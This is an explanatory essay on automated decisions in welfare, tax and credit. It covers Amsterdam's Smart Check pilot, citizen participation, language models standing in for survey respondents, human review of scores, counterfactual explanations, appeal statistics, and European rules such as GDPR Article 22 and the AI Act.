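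In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the project because the city could not rule out that the model discriminated. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that stopping also meant going back to caseworkers, who had wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often in the city's own tests. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agrees that the old process was discriminatory and says the council had always said so.

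The city says citizen participation played a crucial role. Participation did change the variables, but the city rejected the Participation Council's main advice, and Groot Wassink gave the test results, not the council's letter, as his reason for stopping 20 months later. The developers had treated the objection about bias as an engineering task, but no change to the training data could answer the objection that checking everyone was disproportionate. In May 2026 a Dutch state commission urged the government to stop using large-scale data analysis to profile citizens for fraud, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026). The council, which the city had closed by 2024, had asked for something similar.

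### Unpaid work and cover for decisions

In 2020 Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make a system look legitimate. They also pointed out that much participation in machine learning is already work, often without pay or credit. Someone who clicks on pictures of traffic lights to prove she is human may be labelling data for a company. Mushkani describes a related complaint, that communities supply data or approval without gaining influence or benefit.

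In *Power to the People?* (2022), Birhane and other researchers warn that organisations can co-opt participation or confuse it with other activities, and want people to ask who benefits from it. They also count refusing to take part as a form of participation, as the Participation Council did when it stopped meeting the developers. An organisation that records only how many meetings it held would miss the significance of this refusal.

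Taking part takes time, even when it is paid. Lee and colleagues paid $10 an hour, and eight of their 23 participants dropped out after the early sessions because their schedules or jobs changed. *The Right to AI* (2025) adds that people tire of repeated consultations that change nothing. Others may stay away out of fear. *People's Practices in the Face of Data Power*, by Crooks, D'Ignazio and colleagues, discusses the Top400, a list of young people in Amsterdam whom the police and the city considered at risk of crime. Some mothers were afraid that speaking publicly would bring more stigma and reprisals. People also cannot help design a system that officials hide from them, and the city had advised its staff not to mention the word "algorithm", or the model's name, to parents who asked why their child was on the list.

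Listening to people also achieves little if the listeners have no power. Wong (2025), in *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work*, describes Francine, a designer at a large software company. She and a colleague objected to helping a client involved in harming migrant families. Management told them, in effect, to do their jobs, then hired an outside contractor to help the client. Wong argues that tools for ethical design usually assume that designers can change a product, when often only their managers can.

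Meg Young, who studies public participation in technology, says that consulting communities can direct technology to problems they actually have. In Amsterdam, van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living and the paperwork that benefit recipients face. Hans de Zwart, an adviser who also opposed Smart Check, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. Nobody wrongly flagged by such a system would lose money, although it would still need people's data.

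The two cases suggest that participation is more likely to change an outcome when it comes early and directly shapes the design. At the food charity, the staff were unsure what to do and asked people before they had a rule, and the researchers put the answers directly into the software. In Amsterdam, the city consulted the council about two years after the work began, and the council could only advise. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thinks the council would never have supported the project. If he is right, asking the council how to improve the model was unlikely to satisfy it, because it objected to using a model at all.

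Benefit recipients need not have a veto over every check on benefits, since taxpayers have an interest too, and elected representatives exist partly to settle such conflicts. But Amsterdam's elected councillors heard about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot. The city could have given them the Participation Council's letter a year earlier and asked them to vote on it.

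### Language models in place of participants

Consultation is slow and expensive, so some researchers and companies propose asking a language model to answer as a member of the public would. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, gave each transcript to a model, and had it answer survey questions as that person. The model's answers matched the participants' answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. In principle, an agency could question a thousand simulated claimants about a new form in an afternoon.

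Park's models did well because they had the interviews. A designer who wants to avoid interviews would instead give a model a prompt like "you are a 52-year-old cleaner". In a 2025 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson compared four language models given such prompts with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. They found that the models' answers could be closer to what outsiders imagine members of a group would say than to what members do say. The models' answers also varied less than those of real people.

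Both faults have plausible causes. Much of the text about a group comes from people outside it, and authors seldom state their identity, so a model cannot easily distinguish outsiders' accounts from those of members. Training also rewards the most likely answer. If 70 of 100 cleaners would open a letter from the agency the day it came and 30 would leave it for a week, a simulation that always picks the most likely answer produces 100 who open it that day. A manager relying on the simulation would then set a deadline that 30 of the real cleaners might miss.

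The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* summarises research in which people who did not receive benefits overestimated how much recipients trust AI in welfare decisions, even when researchers rewarded them for judging accurately. A model that learned mostly from text by people who don't claim benefits could well make the same error.

Wang and colleagues tested models that are now several generations old, and newer ones may imitate people better. Even so, a simulated council could not withdraw from a project and publish its reasons, as the Participation Council did, and a simulated claimant could not consent on Joan's behalf.

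Language models can still be useful when someone can check what they suggest. Joan's agency could ask one to list reasons why an honest claimant might show an earnings mismatch. Four-weekly pay would probably be on the list, and an analyst could then count the claimants affected in the agency's records. A model could also point out confusing questions in a draft form before claimants have to fill it in. Wang and colleagues accept that simulation may be justified where taking part could harm people, or where simulation supplements human participants without replacing them. But the agency would still have to ask claimants how long they can manage without their rent money.

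## Reviewing single cases and contesting decisions

Even a form that claimants helped to design will give some of them the wrong result. An organisation can look for these people by reading individual errors before launch, having staff check some decisions, giving reasons and hearing appeals. It can then change the system in response. The tax authority's screening of 100,000 people shows how much each step can do. Its software flagged 2,880 people, of whom 1,980 had paid correctly.

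### Reading errors before launch

Developers can see from an error rate how often a system makes mistakes, but not why. Before launch, the tax authority could run its software on old returns that auditors had fully checked, then randomly pick 50 that the software wrongly flagged. Two people would then read everything on file about each taxpayer, including letters and notes that the software never used, and group the cases by the cause of the error.

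Reviewers have to choose wrong flags at random because the mistakes people remember may not be the common ones. A random sample of 50 will miss a cause that accounts for 10% of wrong flags only about 0.5% of the time, but it will miss one that accounts for 1% about 60% of the time.

Suppose the software compares bank deposits with declared income, and 15 of the 50 people had only moved savings between their own accounts. If the developers make the software ignore such transfers, they will prevent about 30% of the wrong flags, sparing 594 people and leaving 1,386 still wrongly flagged. With only 50 cases, the true share of wrong flags caused by such transfers could plausibly be from 19% to 44%. Phoning some of the 50 would also help, since the explanation may not be in any file.

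### Choosing which decisions a person checks

Cen and Raghavan accept that nobody can evaluate every data-driven decision, which is why they tie the care owed to the risk of harm. A rough rule is to have a person check a decision when

$$p \times h > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the decision is wrong, $h$ is the harm if it is, and $c$ is the cost of checking. After the fix, the authority flags 2,286 people, and about 61% of them have paid correctly. If a needless investigation costs an honest taxpayer £60 in time and worry, the expected harm per flag is about £36. Half an hour of an official's time at £25 an hour costs £12.50, so the authority should check every flag before it writes to anyone.

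Organisations often send a case to a person when the score is close to the cutoff or when two equally good models give different results. This catches doubtful predictions but can miss wrong records. If a credit file and a tax record both contain errors about a claimant, the software may give her a score far above the cutoff, and any other model trained on the same records may give the same result. So a person should check any decision that could cost someone her rent money, even if the score is far from the cutoff.

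### What reviewers do with a score

Human review achieves little if the reviewer approves the score without examining it. This can happen because of automation bias, the tendency to believe computers or follow their advice. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) cites a warning that people may "rubber stamp" a computer's decision because they lack the time, context or skills to judge the case. They may also follow it to avoid responsibility.

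Experiments have found less deference to algorithms than this warning suggests. In one study of bail predictions reviewed by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, participants changed only 7% of their predictions after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, the advice made participants more accurate, but they still did worse than the algorithm alone. In the Wisconsin bail experiment, the judge followed the tool's recommendation about 70% of the time. Judges in Virginia used risk scores less over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not show judges relying on scores too much, though high-quality studies cover only a few tools, mostly in the United States.

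In the largest experiment, at a selective American university, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*) trained two models on slightly different admissions records. The models were about equally accurate but put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications, the admissions officer saw the score from one model, chosen at random. A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the models disagreed widely.

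Reassuringly, an applicant's place did not depend on which model the university used. But the admissions officers also had essays and recommendation letters to read, and the university applied no cutoff. Admissions decisions also have no agreed right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the officers corrected mistakes. An official with a few minutes per file and a target to meet might behave differently.

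Reviewers who depart from a score don't always improve on it, and the studies that Lee and colleagues describe have mixed results. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white children were referred for investigation, and the staff who screened child welfare calls narrowed it to 9%. In a related study, call screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. In Kentucky, after a reform set default bail decisions based on a risk score, judges overrode the default to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. In an experiment by Sele and Chugunova, people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

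Reviewers probably help most when they know something relevant that the score leaves out, as the child welfare staff did from the calls. That suggests giving them the whole file and time to read it, and asking the person concerned. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that debates about human oversight focus too much on whether the official uses sound judgement and too little on whether the person being judged can understand and question the decision.

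### Reasons, and a route to a different result

To question a decision, Joan needs to know what it was based on. A counterfactual explanation shows her what would have had to be different to change the result. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this kind of explanation in 2017, partly because it doesn't require anyone to understand the whole model. Joan scored 0.18 and the cutoff was 0.15, so changing any one of three facts would have kept her money coming.

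| If this had been different | Joan's score | What she can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| No earnings mismatch | 0.04 | Send payslips that show two October paydays |
| One adult at her address | 0.06 | Ask the credit agency to correct its file |
| Fewer than two changes of details | 0.10 | Nothing, because both changes were real |

A program usually looks for the smallest change that reverses the result:

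$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x') < 0.15$$

Here $x$ is Joan's record, $x'$ is an altered version, $d$ measures how far apart they are, and $h$ gives the score. If an engineer measures distance by the change in the weighted total, the program will select the bank and phone changes, since they added only 0.7. That is the one explanation Joan can't use, since it amounts to advice never to change banks. Someone has to limit the search to facts that a person can correct or change.

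Recourse is a person's ability to get a better result by changing such facts. It suits a loan applicant who can pay off a card and apply again, but Joan doesn't need to change her life, because the records were misleading. Advice about recourse also assumes that the model stays the same. If a lender replaces its model while an applicant spends a year paying off the card, the new model may still refuse the loan, so the lender should honour its advice for a stated period.

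Even an accurate explanation of the score may not justify the decision. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that technical explanations concentrate on the algorithm and ignore the social setting of the decision. Telling Joan how the software reached 0.18 does not explain why an 18% chance of an overpayment was enough to stop her rent money. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) suggests that a right to explanation should include any evidence that helps people understand the decision. It would help Joan to know that 800 of the 1,000 people flagged that month had been correctly paid.

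Fraud departments worry that explaining decisions will help people cheat. Publishing every weight and cutoff in a scoring model does carry that risk, but telling one claimant that a credit file lists a second adult at her address carries much less.

### How many errors appeals correct

Contestation means challenging a decision with a real chance of changing it. Suppose the tax authority skips the earlier steps and relies on appeals alone. If one in five of the 1,980 wrongly flagged people appeal (396 people) and 80% of them win, the appeals correct 317 errors and leave 1,663 (84%) uncorrected.

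The authority's own figures would look much better than that. Suppose 90 of the 900 evaders also appeal and nine of them win.

| Figure | Value |
|---|---|
| Flagged people who appeal | 17% |
| Flagged people who win an appeal | 11% |
| Appeals that succeed | 67% |
| Flagged people who had paid correctly | 69% |

A manager could truthfully report that 83% of flagged people did not appeal and that the authority reversed only 11% of its flags. Both figures would mislead anyone who assumed that people who do not appeal agree with the decision. The success rate of appeals happens to be close to the true error rate here, but if evaders appealed as often as honest people, the success rate would fall to 58% even though the software had not changed. To find the real error rate, the authority should investigate a random sample of 100 people who did not appeal. It would find that about 66 of them had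 paid correctly.

People may not appeal because they have lost the records, don't know that software was involved, or decide that a small sum isn't worth the trouble. The research organisation KFF found that in 2023, patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of American public health insurance for older people, appealed about 12% of refusals to approve treatment in advance. Insurers wholly or partly reversed about 82% of the refusals that patients appealed. Patients with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal, so the 82% figure can't be applied to all refusals, but it is high enough to give insurers a good reason to check a sample of the refusals that weren't appealed.

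The authority will do much better if it combines appeals with the earlier steps. Suppose reviewers clear half of the people still wrongly flagged after the developers' fix.

| Step | Wrongly flagged people it clears | Wrongly flagged people left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,980 |
| Fix the cause found by reading errors | 594 | 1,386 |
| Have a person read each flagged file | 693 | 693 |
| Hear appeals, at the same rates as before | 111 | 582 |

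All of these rates are invented, and clearing half is optimistic if reviewers are rushed. The order still matters because the first two steps don't require taxpayers to do anything, while appeals help only people who know about the mistake and have the energy to fight it.

### Using successful appeals to fix the system

After a successful appeal, the authority should correct the record that caused the mistake, or the software may flag the same person again next year. It should also look for other people with the same problem, because only about one in six wrongly flagged people wins an appeal. If 50 of the winners had sold a car and the software had counted the money as income, roughly 300 flagged people probably had the same problem. Staff could search the flagged files for car sales and clear those people without waiting for them to appeal. Robodebt's administrators instead kept averaging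 incomes after the tribunal had rejected the practice in individual cases.

Retraining the software on the results of appeals can make it worse. Suppose the developers label flagged people as honest if they won an appeal and as evaders if they didn't. This would mislabel 1,663 honest people as evaders, nearly twice the number of real evaders in the group. The software would learn to keep flagging people who resemble those who didn't appeal. The developers should train it only on cases that someone has investigated, including some chosen at random.

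### What European law requires

The main European rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that relies solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, Article 22(3) entitles the person at least to have a human intervene, to give their own view and to contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must itself contain suitable safeguards.

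A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on each score. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores to banks. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, banks refused loans to applicants with low scores "in almost all cases". The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. The court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), summarises the ruling as permitting scoring only under certain conditions.

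In February 2025 the CJEU ruled that an explanation of an automated decision must enable the person affected to understand and challenge it, as the court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) reports. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. CK's credit score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* adds that the credit scoring company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied but need not hand over the algorithm. If it claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

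*Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* repeats the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban's description of the GDPR's right to contest as "barely articulated". Article 22 doesn't specify who must hear the challenge, how quickly, or whether the decision takes effect in the meantime. The last omission would matter most to Joan, who lost her money before anyone looked at her payslips.

The EU's AI Act adds two provisions for "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. Article 27 requires public bodies, and some private companies, to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they use it. They have to state who is likely to be affected, what harm might result, and how they will handle complaints. Article 86 gives a person a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements.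 According to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), this right applies only when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

In July 2026 the EU postponed most of the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and credit, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

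| Provision | Which decisions it covers | What it gives the affected person | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated, with serious effects | Human intervention, a chance to give her view, a right to contest | Since May 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The same | Meaningful information about the logic used | Since May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Use of high-risk systems by public bodies and some companies | No personal right, but an assessment before use | 2 December 2027 |
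| AI Act, Article 86 | Based on a high-risk system's output, even if a person decides | An explanation | In practice, 2 December 2027 |

The postponement does not mention Article 86, as the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows. But Article 86's right to an explanation applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not start until December 2027. Some people may have to wait longer, because existing systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

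The amendment also lets organisations reuse parts of their data protection assessment in the Article 27 assessment. This avoids duplicated work, but *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi, warns that it could narrow the assessment to data protection risks. An agency could describe its data security and storage in detail without assessing what happens to people whose payments it wrongly stops.

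In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing Article 22's prohibition with a permission subject to conditions. EDRi's *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) objects that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services. An early draft from the member states appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet agreed its own. The existing Article 22 applies until both agree on a text.

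EU law leaves a gap when an official or employer considers a score but really makes the decision themselves. Article 86 of the AI Act entitles the affected person to an explanation but not an appeal, and Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply. That person then has to rely on national law, which usually allows appeals against a benefits office's decision but may not help someone an employer rejects.

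In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses an applicant to give her the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them, whether a person or a program made the decision. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, she can dispute a wrong entry in her credit file, and the credit reporting agency must usually investigate within 30 days. Neither law gives her a right to have a person reconsider the loan. But the right to dispute an entry would fit Joan's case, because her trouble came partly from a credit file that listed her son.

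### Whether individual review costs too much or brings bias back

The cost of review depends on how many cases need it. The software has already cleared about 98% of the 100,000 tax returns, leaving 2,286 flagged files to read. At half an hour each, that takes 1,143 hours, less than a year's work for one official. At £25 an hour, the review costs about £28,600, or £41 for each of the 693 honest taxpayers it spares an investigation. Avoiding those investigations also saves money. The calculation would be different for a company making millions of small decisions a day, which could instead review samples and make its mistakes easy to undo.

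Bias is the more serious objection, given the evidence from Kentucky and Virginia. Suppose the 1,386 wrongly flagged taxpayers are half men and half women, and reviewers clear 60% of the men but only 40% of the women. Then 277 men and 416 women face a needless investigation, compared with 693 of each without the review. The review has created a gap that the software didn't have, and the authority should try to close it, but abolishing the review would leave both groups worse off.

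The comparison depends on reviewers being able only to clear people. If they could also flag people the software had cleared, some women might end up worse off than with no review. Kentucky's judges could override the default in either direction, and the harsher overrides fell disproportionately on Black defendants. To keep the benefits of discretion with less of the risk, officials could let reviewers make a decision milder on their own but require a second person's approval to make it harsher. This would not suit every decision, since a child welfare worker who wrongly closes a case can leave a child in danger.

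Forbidding overrides wouldn't remove human judgement. Lee and colleagues cite research by Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin in a police department and a criminal court, where algorithmic tools tended to move discretion to less visible parts of the organisation. An official who can't change a score may still decide which facts to enter. It is better to let reviewers depart from the score openly, require written reasons, and compare the results across groups. The authority could also have two reviewers read some of the same files independently. If they disagree about whether to clear a taxpayer, the result depends on who opened the file, and their manager can find out why they disagreed.
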